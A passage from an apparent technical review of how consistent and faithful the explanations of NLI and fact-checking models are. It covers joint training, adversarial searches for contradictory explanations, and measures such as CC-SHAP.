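| ROUGE-1 | 35.70 | 35.13 |
| ROUGE-2 | 13.51 | 12.90 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.58 | 30.93 |
| Rank for covering the important points | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Rank for overall quality | 2.03 | 1.90 |
| Rank for avoiding redundancy | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Rank for avoiding contradiction | 1.40 | 1.48 |

ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order. Atanasova and colleagues had expected joint training to raise these scores. They suggest the scores fell because the sentences that most resemble a journalist's justification are not always the ones needed to check the claim. Training on verdicts may have led the joint model to choose more of the necessary sentences and so match the journalist's wording less closely.

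They have some independent support for this. When they trained a verdict model on only the sentences that best matched the justification, its macro F1 was 0.300, compared with 0.313 for the model that read the whole article. The matching sentences evidently left out useful information.

One of their examples is Marco Rubio's half-true claim that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The journalist's short justification mostly repeats what Rubio said. The separate model selected sentences similar to that justification and got a higher ROUGE score. The joint model also selected a sentence reporting that 699,924 trial modifications had been cancelled, "slightly more than half", which is far more useful for checking the claim. However, someone who read only this explanation might well decide that the claim was true rather than half-true, so a more informative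 explanation doesn't necessarily fit the label better.

The ratings are also weak evidence. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between annotators and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.26 for coverage and 0.32 for overall quality. It was −0.1 for contradiction, the criterion closest to consistency, so the joint model's slightly worse rank there is almost no evidence about consistency. One of the three annotators preferred the separate model overall.

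In another test, annotators read an explanation and decided whether the claim was true or false. Both annotators chose the correct answer for 24 of the joint model's 80 explanations (30.0%) and 19 of the separate model's 80 (23.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both annotators judged that an explanation gave too little information less often for the joint model (18.8%) than for the separate model (25.0%). But like Wiegreffe and colleagues, Atanasova and colleagues compared the answers with the correct labels, not with the model's own verdicts. Those verdicts had a macro F1 of 0.323, so they must often have been wrong, and an explanation that led readers to the correct answer would have contradicted a wrong verdict.

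The pretrained model seems to partly determine which output benefits from joint training. Cekinel and Karagoz trained T5 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions, on both tasks jointly and on each task alone. For the explanation-only version, they kept almost the same network and set the weight of the label loss to zero, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled.

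| Model and dataset | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, joint | ROUGE-L, separate | ROUGE-L, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, PUBHEALTH | 71.05 | 70.32 | 27.16 | 28.60 |
| Flan-T5, PUBHEALTH | 73.56 | 76.64 | 29.54 | 28.41 |
| T5, e-FEVER | 73.61 | 75.26 | 65.09 | 67.26 |
| Flan-T5, e-FEVER | 78.87 | 79.91 | 67.92 | 65.88 |

Joint training increased overlap with the reference explanations for T5 and reduced it for Flan-T5, but this pattern depended on how the researchers weighted the losses. When they let the loss weights adjust during training, joint Flan-T5 scored 67.97 for ROUGE-L on e-FEVER, within a tenth of a point of the separate model's score, and its accuracy was still slightly higher at 79.02. They warn that some settings caused large fluctuations in performance, and they report only the best results. They did not test whether the explanations from joint or separate models agreed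 with the verdicts.

### Later joint verifiers

Joint training can fail badly if a dataset has labels that are new to the pretrained model. Yang and Rocha (2024), in *Take It Easy*, trained a 3-billion-parameter version of T5 on AVeriTeC and PUBHEALTH. T5 had already learned the three NLI labels, but both datasets have a fourth, which they called "mixture". Their method, label-adaptive self-rationalization, first trains the model to predict only the verdict, then trains it again on the same claims to produce the verdict followed by an explanation.

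| Training | AVeriTeC: macro F1 | AVeriTeC: F1 on "mixture" | PUBHEALTH: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 66.3 | 29.5 | 74.1 |
| Joint from the start | 44.2 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Verdict first, then joint | 69.4 | 32.7 | 72.3 |

The model trained jointly from the start never correctly identified a mixed claim in AVeriTeC. A plausible reason is that, as in WT5, most of the loss comes from the explanation, and only 195 of the roughly 3,000 training claims have the "mixture" label. The two-step model trained for twice as long, but that can't be the main reason for its success, because the verdict-only model reached 66.3 with as many passes through the data as the joint model.

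The second step needs few explanations. With 64 explanations written by GPT-3.5, the two-step model averaged 66.9 on AVeriTeC over three samples, compared with 44.2 for the model trained jointly from the start on all the human explanations. Most of the two-step model's ability to choose verdicts therefore came from training on verdicts alone.

The two-step method slightly raised the explanations' ROUGE-L score on AVeriTeC, from 23 to 25, and made almost no difference on PUBHEALTH. Yang and Rocha also had language models rate the explanations, but gave these raters the correct label instead of the predicted verdict, so the ratings do not measure whether the explanations agree with the verdicts either.

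One of their examples shows how a model might appear consistent without giving a sensible reason. A newspaper had printed a Ku Klux Klan recruitment flyer in full as part of a news story, and the claim that it "ran a KKK ad" is labeled "mixture". The model trained jointly from the start generated an explanation that listed the newspaper's reproduction of the flyer under "What's true" and the irrelevant statement that the newspaper "did not pay for the ad" under "What's false". PUBHEALTH's explanations of mixed claims often use these two headings, so a judge could infer the label "mixture" from the headings alone.

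Results from newer models don't settle whether joint training is better. Zhang and colleagues built MEVER to check claims against both text and images, and trained it with an extra loss meant to make the explanation fit the verdict. On their dataset of claims about charts in AI papers, its verdicts had a macro F1 of 71.6 with the correct evidence supplied, compared with 70.0 for the best competing system. Its explanations also had the highest ROUGE-L score, 34.5, one point above the next best. But the competing systems differ from MEVER in many ways besides joint training, and the researchers did not train its two parts separately for comparison. They scored explanations by overlap with reference texts, so the results don't show how often MEVER's explanations support its verdicts.

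Another experiment shows that sharing parameters does not by itself make a model's explanations agree with its labels. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models to explain a piece of code and also label its properties, such as how its running time grows with the length of the input. They deliberately paired the training code with explanations of other programs, and the models learned this mismatch. Given a sorting function, a model produced the correct labels but wrote that the code "computes the sum of a list with a single pass". Its explanations gave the correct running time in only about 18% of cases, while random guessing among the three options would achieve 33%. Starting from a pretrained model made no difference, nor did adding a loss that linked the labels to the model's internal representation of the explanation.

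## Searching for inputs that produce contradictory explanations

The comparisons between joint and separate models scored one input at a time, so they could not catch contradictions like the snowboarding pair. Finding such pairs requires several inputs with the same context, but SNLI has only about three hypotheses for each premise. Camburu and colleagues (2019) therefore used a program to generate new hypotheses.

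### Working backwards from a contradiction

The search starts with a contradictory explanation and works back to an input that might produce it, because trying hypotheses at random until the model contradicted itself could take a very long time. One of the pairs it found has the premise "A family walking with a soldier".

1. The model labels the hypothesis "A group of people strolling" as entailment and explains that "A family is a group of people." From here on, the premise stays fixed and only the hypothesis varies.
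2. A program writes statements that contradict this explanation, including "A family is not a group of people."
3. A separate network, the reverse model, takes the premise and one of these statements and outputs a hypothesis that the statement might explain. Here it proposed "A group of people walking down a street."
4. The original model receives the premise with the new hypothesis. It chose the label "contradiction" and explained that "A family is not a group of people."
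5. The program checks whether the new explanation is identical to one of the statements from step 2. In this case it was, so the program recorded a contradiction.

The reverse model has the same design as the network that writes the explanations, but it learned to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. On test data it reproduced the original hypothesis word for word 32.78% of the time. It doesn't need to be more accurate, because any realistic hypothesis that triggers the contradictory explanation is enough.

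Most adversarial attacks on language models change an input slightly or paraphrase it, then look for a wrong answer, which requires knowing the right one. A search for contradictory explanations doesn't require correct labels, because if two explanations can't both be true, at least one must be false.

Step 2 relies on handwritten rules. If an explanation contains "not" or "n't", the program deletes the negation. It never adds one, because that might produce an ungrammatical sentence. The program also uses templates that e-SNLI's crowdworkers tended to follow without being told to, such as "X is a type of Y" for entailment, "not all X are Y" for neutral and "X is not Y" for contradiction. When an explanation matches a template for one label, the program puts the same X and Y into the templates for the other two. "Dog is a type of animal" gives 15 kinds of statement, including "not all dog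 are animal" and "dog is the opposite of animal". Only 2.6% of the test items fitted none of the rules.

Not all of these statements contradict the explanation. One of the 15, "dog is not the same as animal", is true even though a dog is a type of animal. Two labels exclude each other only for the same pair of sentences, and here the hypothesis changes. Moving an explanation from one label's template to another's therefore doesn't always create an inconsistency, although Camburu and colleagues reason that it should because the labels exclude each other. For the premise "Biker riding through the forest", they report the pair "Biker and man are different" and "A biker is a man", but a reader could accept both.

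### From 1,044 pairs to 443

Camburu and colleagues ran the search on SNLI's 9,824 test items and found 1,044 cases in which a new hypothesis led to a contradictory explanation. Different hypotheses often produced the same two explanations, and removing these repeats left 540 distinct pairs. The researchers then read 100 of these pairs and judged that 82 of the new hypotheses were realistic. Most of the others repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." The final estimate is therefore

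540 × 0.82 ≈ 443 pairs

443 / 9,824 ≈ 4.51%

Since the 82% comes from a sample of 100, the number of realistic pairs could be between about 400 and 480. The researchers report no similar check of whether the explanations conflict, so pairs like the one about the biker may inflate the figure. But the search also misses every contradiction that the model words differently from the statements on the search's list.

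The researchers also looked for contradictions by hand and found none. They read the first 50 test items, then some explanations containing words that had appeared in detected contradictions. These were a random 20 of the 1,150 explanations that mention a woman and all 16 that mention snowboarding. The researchers also tried some hypotheses that earlier work had designed to confuse NLI models. When the premise described a bird above water and the hypothesis mentioned a swan, the model correctly explained that not all birds are swans. When the two words were swapped, it correctly explained that a swan is a bird.

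The manual result doesn't conflict with the 4.51%. The search generates new hypotheses, so most of the contradictions it finds involve an input that isn't in the test set and can't be found by reading it. Camburu and colleagues take the manual result as a sign that the model does not contradict itself frequently. The 4.51% measures how easily someone can provoke contradictions, not how often ordinary users would see them.

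The attack targeted the explain-then-predict pipeline, so the label nearly always agrees with the explanation, even when the explanation contradicts an earlier one. In the pair about the family, the explanation "A family is not a group of people" is false, but it supports the label "contradiction" well. Because the pipeline is not a joint model, the result can't show whether joint training helps.

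### eKnowIA and the joint model WT5

The first such test of a joint model came from Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*. They attacked a 220-million-parameter version of WT5. They refer to the original search as eIA, for "explanation inconsistency attack". (It also appears as InconsistVerif in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020).) Their own version, eKnowIA, keeps the reverse model and the exact match but replaces the templates with rules that should work for more than one dataset:

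- Negation: the program removes "not" where it occurs, and adds it to sentences of simple forms such as "A is B" or "A has B".
- Antonyms: it replaces one adjective or adverb with its opposite, which it looks up in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge.
- Nouns: if the last word of the explanation is a noun, it substitutes an unrelated one, such as "plant" for "human".

ConceptNet contains some mistakes. For example, it lists "man" as the opposite of "person", which would make "A biker is a man" and "A biker is a person" count as a contradiction. After looking through 3,000 detected contradictions, the researchers blocked eight such entries. They also discarded pairs in which both explanations contain a negation, since "A dog is not a car" and "A dog is not a bike" are both true.

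Jang and colleagues report two measures:

success rate = test items with at least one contradiction / all test items

hit rate = contradictions found / contradictory statements tried

The table compares the two searches on WT5. As before, people checked a sample of the new hypotheses for e-SNLI. They judged 84% of those for WT5 to be natural, and the researchers reduced the counts accordingly.

| Dataset | Search | Time | Success rate | Contradictions found / statements tried |
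|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Original | 10 days | 2.19% | 384 / 24 million |
| e-SNLI | eKnowIA | 40 minutes | 12.88% | 1,494 / 88,000 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | Original | 2.5 days | 0.32% | 5 / 5 million |
| CoS-E v1.0 | eKnowIA | 5 minutes | 0.95% | 13 / 11,000 |

On e-SNLI, eKnowIA found contradictory explanations for almost six times as many test items as the original search, in a small fraction of the time. The original search tried about 2,400 statements per test item, and eKnowIA tried about nine. The difference in results probably comes from the exact-match requirement. WT5 is unlikely to generate "not all dog are animal", so nearly all of the template statements are wasted. Changing one word of a sentence that WT5 generated usually gives another sentence that it might generate.

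The original search's 2.19% on WT5 and the pipeline's 4.51% measure different things. The 4.51% is the number of distinct pairs of explanations divided by the number of test items, while the 2.19% is a success rate, which counts each affected item once. Success rates also depend heavily on the search. The rate for the same model rose from 2.19% to 12.88% when the search changed, so a low rate may only mean that the search was weak.

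### Does a better explanation mean fewer contradictions?

Jang and colleagues also ran eKnowIA on NILE and CAGE, neither of which is a joint model in the way WT5 is. NILE, a system for NLI, generates an explanation for each possible label and then chooses among them. In CAGE, Rajani and colleagues' system for CoS-E, a language model writes an explanation as input to a classifier. For each model, people rated how well 200 explanations justified the answers, from 0 to 1.

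| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Success rate | Hit rate | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE | e-SNLI | 90.7 | 3.13 | 2.27 | 0.80 |
| WT5 | e-SNLI | 90.6 | 12.88 | 1.70 | 0.76 |
| CAGE | CoS-E v1.0 | 61.4 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| WT5 | CoS-E v1.0 | 65.1 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The search found inconsistencies on about four times as many e-SNLI items for the joint model, WT5, as for NILE, perhaps mainly because it tried more contradictory statements on WT5. NILE has the higher hit rate, so a given statement was more likely to succeed against NILE than against WT5. The number of affected items and the hit rate can rank models differently because the rules don't apply equally often to every model's explanations. If NILE's affected items had about as many contradictions each as WT5's, the search tried only about 16,000 statements on NILE, compared with 88,000 on WT5. A fair comparison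 would give each model the same number of attempts per item.

Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations do not necessarily mean fewer inconsistencies. They cite CoS-E, where people preferred WT5's explanations to CAGE's, but the search found more contradictions in WT5's. CoS-E v1.0 has 950 test questions, so the search's success rates correspond to only nine questions for WT5 and four for CAGE. This difference could easily be due to chance.

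The conclusion is still reasonable because raters see one explanation at a time. "Snowboarding is done outside" looks just as good to them whether or not the model generates a contradictory explanation for another input.

### When the verdict changes and when it doesn't

Some of WT5's contradictions begin with a wrong label. Given the premise that a man is riding his dirt bike through the air in the desert, WT5 labelled "A man is on a motorbike" as entailment, with the explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike." It labelled "The man is riding a motorbike" as contradiction, with the explanation "A dirt bike is not a motorbike." The second label is wrong, and its explanation is a false statement that would justify the label if it were true. Similarly, for a premise about cultivating a watery field with a water buffalo, WT5 labelled "Two people are using a plant" as entailment, with the explanation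 "A water buffalo is a plant."

In cases like these, the contradiction arises because the explanation follows the verdict closely. If a model's explanation always supports its verdict, then a wrong verdict must come with an explanation that contains a false statement or a bad inference. A search can often find a correct explanation of another input that contradicts it. WT5 gets 9.4% of its e-SNLI verdicts wrong, so there are many opportunities to find such pairs. A model with a looser connection might have written "A dirt bike is a motorbike" next to the wrong label, which would have failed a test of label–explanation agreement but avoided a contradiction between inputs. Fewer contradictions across inputs are therefore not evidence that the explanation is more closely tied to the verdict.

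In other contradictions, the verdict stays the same and only the explanation changes. For CoS-E, the search keeps the question and the correct answer fixed and varies the two wrong options. One CoS-E question is what would kill you first on the surface of the sun, given that the sun produces energy in two forms. With the options "heat", "light" and "life on earth", CAGE answered "heat" with the explanation "the sun produces heat and light." When the search replaced "life on earth" with "darkness", CAGE still answered "heat", but its explanation changed to "the sun produces heat and darkness."

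Both answers are correct, so a test of verdicts alone would find nothing wrong. The word "darkness" presumably came from the new option. Neither explanation gives a reason heat would kill someone before light does, which is perhaps why the explanation could change without affecting the answer.

NILE did something similar with a premise about young adults protecting plants. It labelled both "The adults are young" and "The young adults are underdeveloped" as entailment. Its explanation for the first was that young adults are young, and for the second that young adults are seniors. The second hypothesis is strange and its explanation doesn't support it, so that example would also fail a check on its own.

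A model can also contradict itself while giving the same label. In another test, Jang and colleagues gave a version of WT5 extra background knowledge and a premise about a family feeling ocean waves lap at their feet. The model labelled both "A family is at the beach" and "The family is not at the beach" as entailment, and each time it explained that the waves implied the hypothesis. The two verdicts cannot both be right. In fact-checking, the equivalent would be marking a claim and its negation as supported by the same evidence.

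### Keeping the evidence fixed and varying the claim

The search can also be applied to fact-checking, with the evidence in place of the premise and the claim in place of the hypothesis. For example, E-BART generated an explanation that its evidence "does not say whether" CBS was the network that aired *The Millers*. A search would keep that evidence, write the contradictory statement that the evidence does name the network, and use a reverse model to generate another claim, perhaps "*The Millers* was a CBS series". If E-BART then generated an explanation that the evidence names CBS as the network, its two explanations of the same evidence would contradict each other.

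Nobody appears to have published a search like this for a fact-checking model. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 38 attacks that invent or alter claims, 13 that invent or alter evidence, and others that do both. It classifies attacks by whether they target the verdict or the retrieval of evidence. Its description of a fact-checking system includes a final stage that writes a justification, but it lists no attacks that aim to make justifications contradict each other. Some attacks use a justification, but only as a guide for writing misleading evidence. The survey leaves out NLI, so it does not cover the searches by Camburu and Jang. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), which attacks fact-checkers that search the web, likewise names the claim and the retrieved evidence as the two main points of attack.

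The lack of such work is a little surprising, because the attack would be fairly realistic. *DECEIVE-AFC* alters only claims because, it argues, outsiders can rarely control the evidence that a fact-checker finds on the open web. A search for contradictory explanations would need no more access than the ability to alter claims. It would also avoid the need to preserve the correct label, which Liu and colleagues point out is necessary in attacks on verdicts for a changed verdict to count as an error.

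The search would be harder than in NLI, however, partly because changing the claim can also change the evidence if the system finds its own. Liu and colleagues report that rewriting FEVER claims in a conversational style reduced one retriever's recall from 90% to 72.2%. Two explanations might then conflict because they describe different documents, and researchers would learn little from the contradiction about the model that wrote them. To avoid this, they would have to supply the same documents for both claims.

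The documents may also disagree. If one source reports 40 deaths and another reports 60, a model might cite the first when checking "At least 40 people died" and the second when checking "Over 50 people died". The explanations would contradict each other if each stated its number as fact, but not if each named its source. A search on AVeriTeC, which has a separate verdict for conflicting evidence, would need to distinguish these two cases.

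A model can also be inconsistent by giving the same reason for opposite verdicts, even if its explanations don't contradict each other. Camburu and colleagues imagine a recommender system that tells a user that one film is a bad recommendation "because X is a horror movie" and that another is a good one "because Z is a horror movie". Both films may well be horror films. A fact-checker might likewise reject one claim because its only source is a press release and accept another for the same reason. To find such cases, a search has to compare verdicts as well as explanations.

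### Verdicts on related claims

More evidence exists on whether the verdicts themselves are consistent. In experiments published in 2025, researchers gave language models facts from a knowledge graph, a database in which each entry links two things by a relation. The prompt contained relevant entries and asked whether a particular fact was correct. The researchers also asked about the negation of the fact and about combinations of facts, and counted the answers as consistent if

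answer(not p) = not answer(p)

answer(p and q) = answer(p) and answer(q)

with a similar rule for "or". Llama 2 7B broke the second rule on a pair of facts about gymnastics. It rejected the fact that artistic gymnastics takes place in Brazil and accepted that it was a sport at the 2012 Summer Olympics, but when asked about both together it said yes. The table gives percentages for models without any extra training.

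| Model | Fact and negation: accuracy | Fact and negation: consistency | "p and q": accuracy | "p and q": consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87 | 76 | 39 | 47 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90 | 81 | 61 | 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 77 | 53 | 91 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 91 | 97 | 95 |

GPT-4o is clearly the most consistent of these models, which date from 2023 and 2024, but it did worse on harder combinations. On 100 chains such as "Oceania contains New Zealand, and New Zealand contains Auckland", its answers for the chain matched its answers for the conclusion, that Oceania contains Auckland, only 64% of the time. Model size alone did not help much with negation, since the largest Llama model was the least consistent.

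A model's answers to a fact and its negation contradict each other exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so consistency on negation is closely related to accuracy. For every 100 pairs (200 answers), Llama 2 13B gave about 20 wrong answers and contradicted itself on 19 pairs, so it was almost never wrong about both halves of a pair.

The researchers also wrote negations for 800 FEVER claims, which are ordinary sentences, and got quite different results. Gemma 2B, a small model, was 73% accurate and 95% consistent before any extra training. For every 100 pairs of a claim and its negation, that means about 54 wrong answers but only five contradictions, so the model was wrong about both statements in about 24 pairs. In those pairs it rejected the true statement and accepted the false one, so its answers were consistent and a search for contradictions would miss the errors.

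The models weren't asked for explanations in any of these experiments, but the results suggest how common contradictory ones might be. If GPT-4o had explained every answer and every explanation had supported its answer, about 9% of the pairs would have contained arguments for incompatible conclusions. Explanations can also conflict when the verdicts agree, as in the sun question.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* does compare explanations. It keeps the claim the same and changes the instruction. The model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and several on the assumption that it is false. An NLI model then estimates the probability of a contradiction for each pair with one explanation from each side, and the method averages these estimates:

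mean contradiction = (1/K²) × Σ p(contradiction between rᵢ⁺ and rⱼ⁻)

Here K is the number of explanations on each side, and r⁺ and r⁻ are explanations generated under the "true" and "false" assumptions. Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the answer might generate, under both assumptions, an explanation that the capital is Canberra. An uncertain model might hedge under only one assumption, with the explanation that people often mistake Sydney for the capital.

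Telling a model to assume that a claim is true, and then that it is false, is useful for judging how stable its position is. But if the model argues for each assumption in turn, it may only be following instructions. In Camburu and colleagues' search, the model always has the same task, and the input contains no instruction to take a side.

### Why exact matching fails on long explanations

Most of the contradictions above involve explanations of four to ten words. Exact matching depends on explanations being this short, because the model's new explanation counts as a contradiction only if it is identical to a statement that a program wrote in advance. Suppose the reverse model has found a suitable input, and each word of the model's explanation has a 90% chance of matching the prepared statement, given that the earlier words matched. A six-word explanation then matches 53% of the time. A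 60-word explanation matches about 0.2% of the time, even if it contradicts the original just as clearly.

Camburu and colleagues cite a related attack by Cheng and colleagues that shows a similar drop at much shorter lengths. The attack tried to make summarization models include chosen words anywhere in the summary, and it succeeded 99% of the time for one word but only 37% of the time for three. An attack that targets a whole explanation must produce every word in the right order.

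Long explanations are also harder to contradict by changing a word. Adding "not" is enough to contradict "A dirt bike is a motorbike". But if a program inserts "not" into the second sentence of a five-sentence fact-check, the other four still support the original conclusion, so the paragraph contradicts itself. A competent model is unlikely to write that paragraph for any claim. The program would have to rewrite the whole explanation to support the opposite view coherently, and there are a great many ways to do that. Jang and colleagues did not test their search on long inputs or long explanations because they knew of no suitable datasets. The explanations in PUBHEALTH and LIAR-PLUS are often several sentences long.

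Alternatively, a second model could check whether two explanations conflict. Camburu and colleagues suggested training one, and a current language model could probably do this without special training. However, comparing explanations sentence by sentence can produce many false alarms. If an NLI model compares every sentence of one ten-sentence explanation with every sentence of another, it makes 100 comparisons. With the 2% error rate assumed earlier for local coherence, and independent errors, it would report at least one contradiction in 87% of pairs that have none. Having a language model compare the two explanations as a whole would avoid accumulating errors over 100 comparisons, but someone would still need to check a sample of its decisions by hand.

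With language models, researchers would also have to rule out ordinary randomness. Pavlíček and colleagues found that repeating an identical request can change the verdict, so a model that contradicts an earlier explanation after someone changes the claim might have done so anyway. Running the original claim several times would show how often the model contradicts itself without any change, and only contradictions above that rate would be due to the new claim.

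## Do verdict and explanation depend on the same parts of the input?

Some words in SNLI hint at the label, which could lead a joint model to base its verdict and its explanation on different parts of the input. Suppose the premise is "A man is jogging" and the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping". The model might choose "contradiction" from the word "sleeping" alone, and then explain that a man can't jog and sleep at the same time. To detect this, researchers have to measure how each output depends on the input.

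Wiegreffe and colleagues designed two such tests for their joint T5 models, whose explanations had pointed to the correct answer more often than an explanation-only model's. The tests measure label–explanation association, the degree to which the label and explanation come from shared computation in the model.

### Adding noise until the outputs fail

T5 represents each input token as an embedding, a list of numbers. In the test of robustness equivalence, Wiegreffe and colleagues add random noise to these numbers while the trained model is running. The noise is Gaussian with a mean of zero, and they raise its variance from 0 to 35. At each level they count how many labels change and measure how well the explanations help another model predict the correct label. There are four possible outcomes:

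| | Explanation stays stable | Explanation breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Label stays stable | compatible with association | evidence against it |
| Label breaks down | evidence against it | compatible with association |

One of their examples is the CoS-E question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends.

| Noise variance | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | have fun | "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" |
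| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 20 | fragments of the question | "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
| 30 | "a indigestion", over and over | none |

The wording of the explanation changes at low noise levels, but it still supports the label. At a variance of 20, both the label and the explanation fail. The overall results on CoS-E v1.0 follow the same pattern. Label accuracy fell most between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Conclusions were similar for CoS-E v1.11 and e-SNLI, so the joint models passed the test on all three datasets.

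This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because enough noise will break any model. Two separately trained T5 models might well fail at about the same level if noise were added to their embeddings. Testing such a pair would have shown how much of the result comes from sharing a model, but Wiegreffe and colleagues tested only joint models. The noise levels tested are also far apart. If the label failed at a variance of 16 and the explanation at 19, measurements at 15 and 20 would make them appear to fail together.

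The output format also makes joint failure more likely. The model has to write a marker between the label and the explanation. Under heavy noise it often omits the marker, and the researchers then count the label as wrong because they can't tell where it ends.

In another example, a man wants air conditioning while he watches a game, and the model must say where it will be installed. Up to a variance of 15, the model answered "house" and explained that a house is the only place with air conditioning. At 20, it answered "movie theatre", explaining that this is "the only option that is not a movie". The label and the explanation changed together, but because the model writes its label first, the explanation may have followed the new label, regardless of which parts of the question led to that label.

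### Masking the words that matter

The test of feature importance agreement compares the input words behind each output more directly. Wiegreffe and colleagues use gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly:

importance of token i for the label = Σ ‖∂(score of output token k) / ∂xᵢ‖₁, summed over the label's tokens k

Here xᵢ is the embedding of input token i, and the score is the number the model gives an output token before converting scores into probabilities. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Summing over the explanation's tokens instead gives each input token's importance for the explanation.

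The researchers then test whether tokens that matter for one output also matter for the other:

1. They rank the tokens of every input by importance for the label.
2. They mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% in both the training and the test data. An average e-SNLI input has about 20 tokens, so this removes two, four or six.
3. They train a new model on the masked data and measure the quality of its explanations.
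4. They compare it with a model trained on data in which the same share of tokens was masked at random.

They also do the reverse, masking the tokens most important for the explanation and measuring label accuracy. Retraining matters because a model not trained on masked inputs might do badly whichever tokens were masked.

On all three datasets, masking the tokens that mattered for one output damaged the other output more than random masking did. Label accuracy fell less when the researchers masked the tokens important for the explanation than when they masked those important for the label, so the two sets of tokens partly overlap.

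The standard for passing was low. The researchers required a result "notably different from random" in at least one direction and did not say how large a difference counts. Random masking often removes words like "a" and "is", so almost any method that picks out content words should do more damage.

In the jogging example, the verdict comes from a shortcut that the explanation doesn't mention, but both outputs depend on the word "sleeping". Masking that word would harm both, so the model would pass the test. Two mechanisms that share only the words they respond to can therefore show feature importance agreement. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe their tests as a necessary sanity check that is not sufficient to show that an explanation is faithful.

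### Comparing contributions with CC-SHAP

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) criticise those tests for loose thresholds and for settings chosen without justification and never varied. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, calculates how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. It gives a continuous score and needs no noise, edited inputs or retraining.

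The contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory. To calculate one, a program hides different combinations of input tokens and records the probability of the model's output each time. A token's Shapley value is the average change in probability when that token becomes visible, with every order of revealing the tokens counted equally. The method then has three steps:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|

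cⱼ = average of rⱼ over all output tokens

CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance between the answer's c values and the explanation's c values

Here φⱼ is the Shapley value of input token j. Dividing by the total makes the answer and the explanation comparable even if their probabilities differ greatly. The score is 1 if the contributions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites.

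Suppose the jogging example had only three input tokens, "man", "jogging" and "sleeping". The probability of "contradiction" is 0.40 with all three hidden and 0.70 with all three visible. The Shapley values divide this increase of 0.30 among the three tokens. The explanation has two words, "jog" and "sleep", and the program averages their ratios.

| | man | jogging | sleeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: Shapley value | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
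| Answer: ratio | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Explanation: ratio for "jog" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Explanation: ratio for "sleep" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Explanation: average | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

CC-SHAP = (0.1×0.1 + 0.1×0.5 + 0.8×0.4) / (0.81 × 0.65) ≈ 0.72

The score is fairly high because "sleeping" contributes to both outputs, even though the shortcut isn't apparent from the explanation. The score can also be negative, because a token can make an output less likely. If the explanation's averages were 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, the score would be about −0.34.

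When the model writes its explanation, the prompt also contains the answer it has just given. CC-SHAP leaves out the answer's tokens and compares only the contributions of tokens in the original input. An explanation could depend almost entirely on the answer, and its score would still be based only on the small contributions from the original input.

Parcalabescu and Frank scored 11 models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows average scores for explanations written after the answer. In ComVE, the model has to find the sentence that goes against common sense. "Chat" versions had further training to follow instructions or hold conversations.

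| Model | e-SNLI: base | e-SNLI: chat | ComVE: base | ComVE: chat | Causal judgement: base | Causal judgement: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.27 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 | −0.09 | 0.11 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

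The chat versions usually scored higher, except for Falcon 40B, and model size had no clear effect. But all the scores were low, with no average above 0.26 across the five tasks, so the answers and explanations depended on the input in largely unrelated ways. Many of the answers were also little better than guesses. On e-SNLI, where guessing gets 33% right, only Mistral's chat version reached 50%.

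Vision-language models can rely more on the image when explaining an answer than when producing it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, found that four models relied overwhelmingly on the text when answering. On one set of questions about images, the text accounted for 85% to 97% of the contributions. When the models explained their answers, the image's share rose by between 1 and 30 percentage points. On multiple-choice tasks, three of the four had mostly negative CC-SHAP scores. The exception was mPLUG-Owl3, the newest model, whose use of the image changed less between answering and explaining. A reader of an explanation full of visual details would probably overestimate how much the image had influenced the answer.

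### From a hundred examples to 85,000

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so scoring 85,000 answers with one explanation each would take almost eight months of continuous computing. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) replaced Shapley values with two methods that need less computation, and scored over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The questions were multiple-choice, and each model wrote five explanations per answer.

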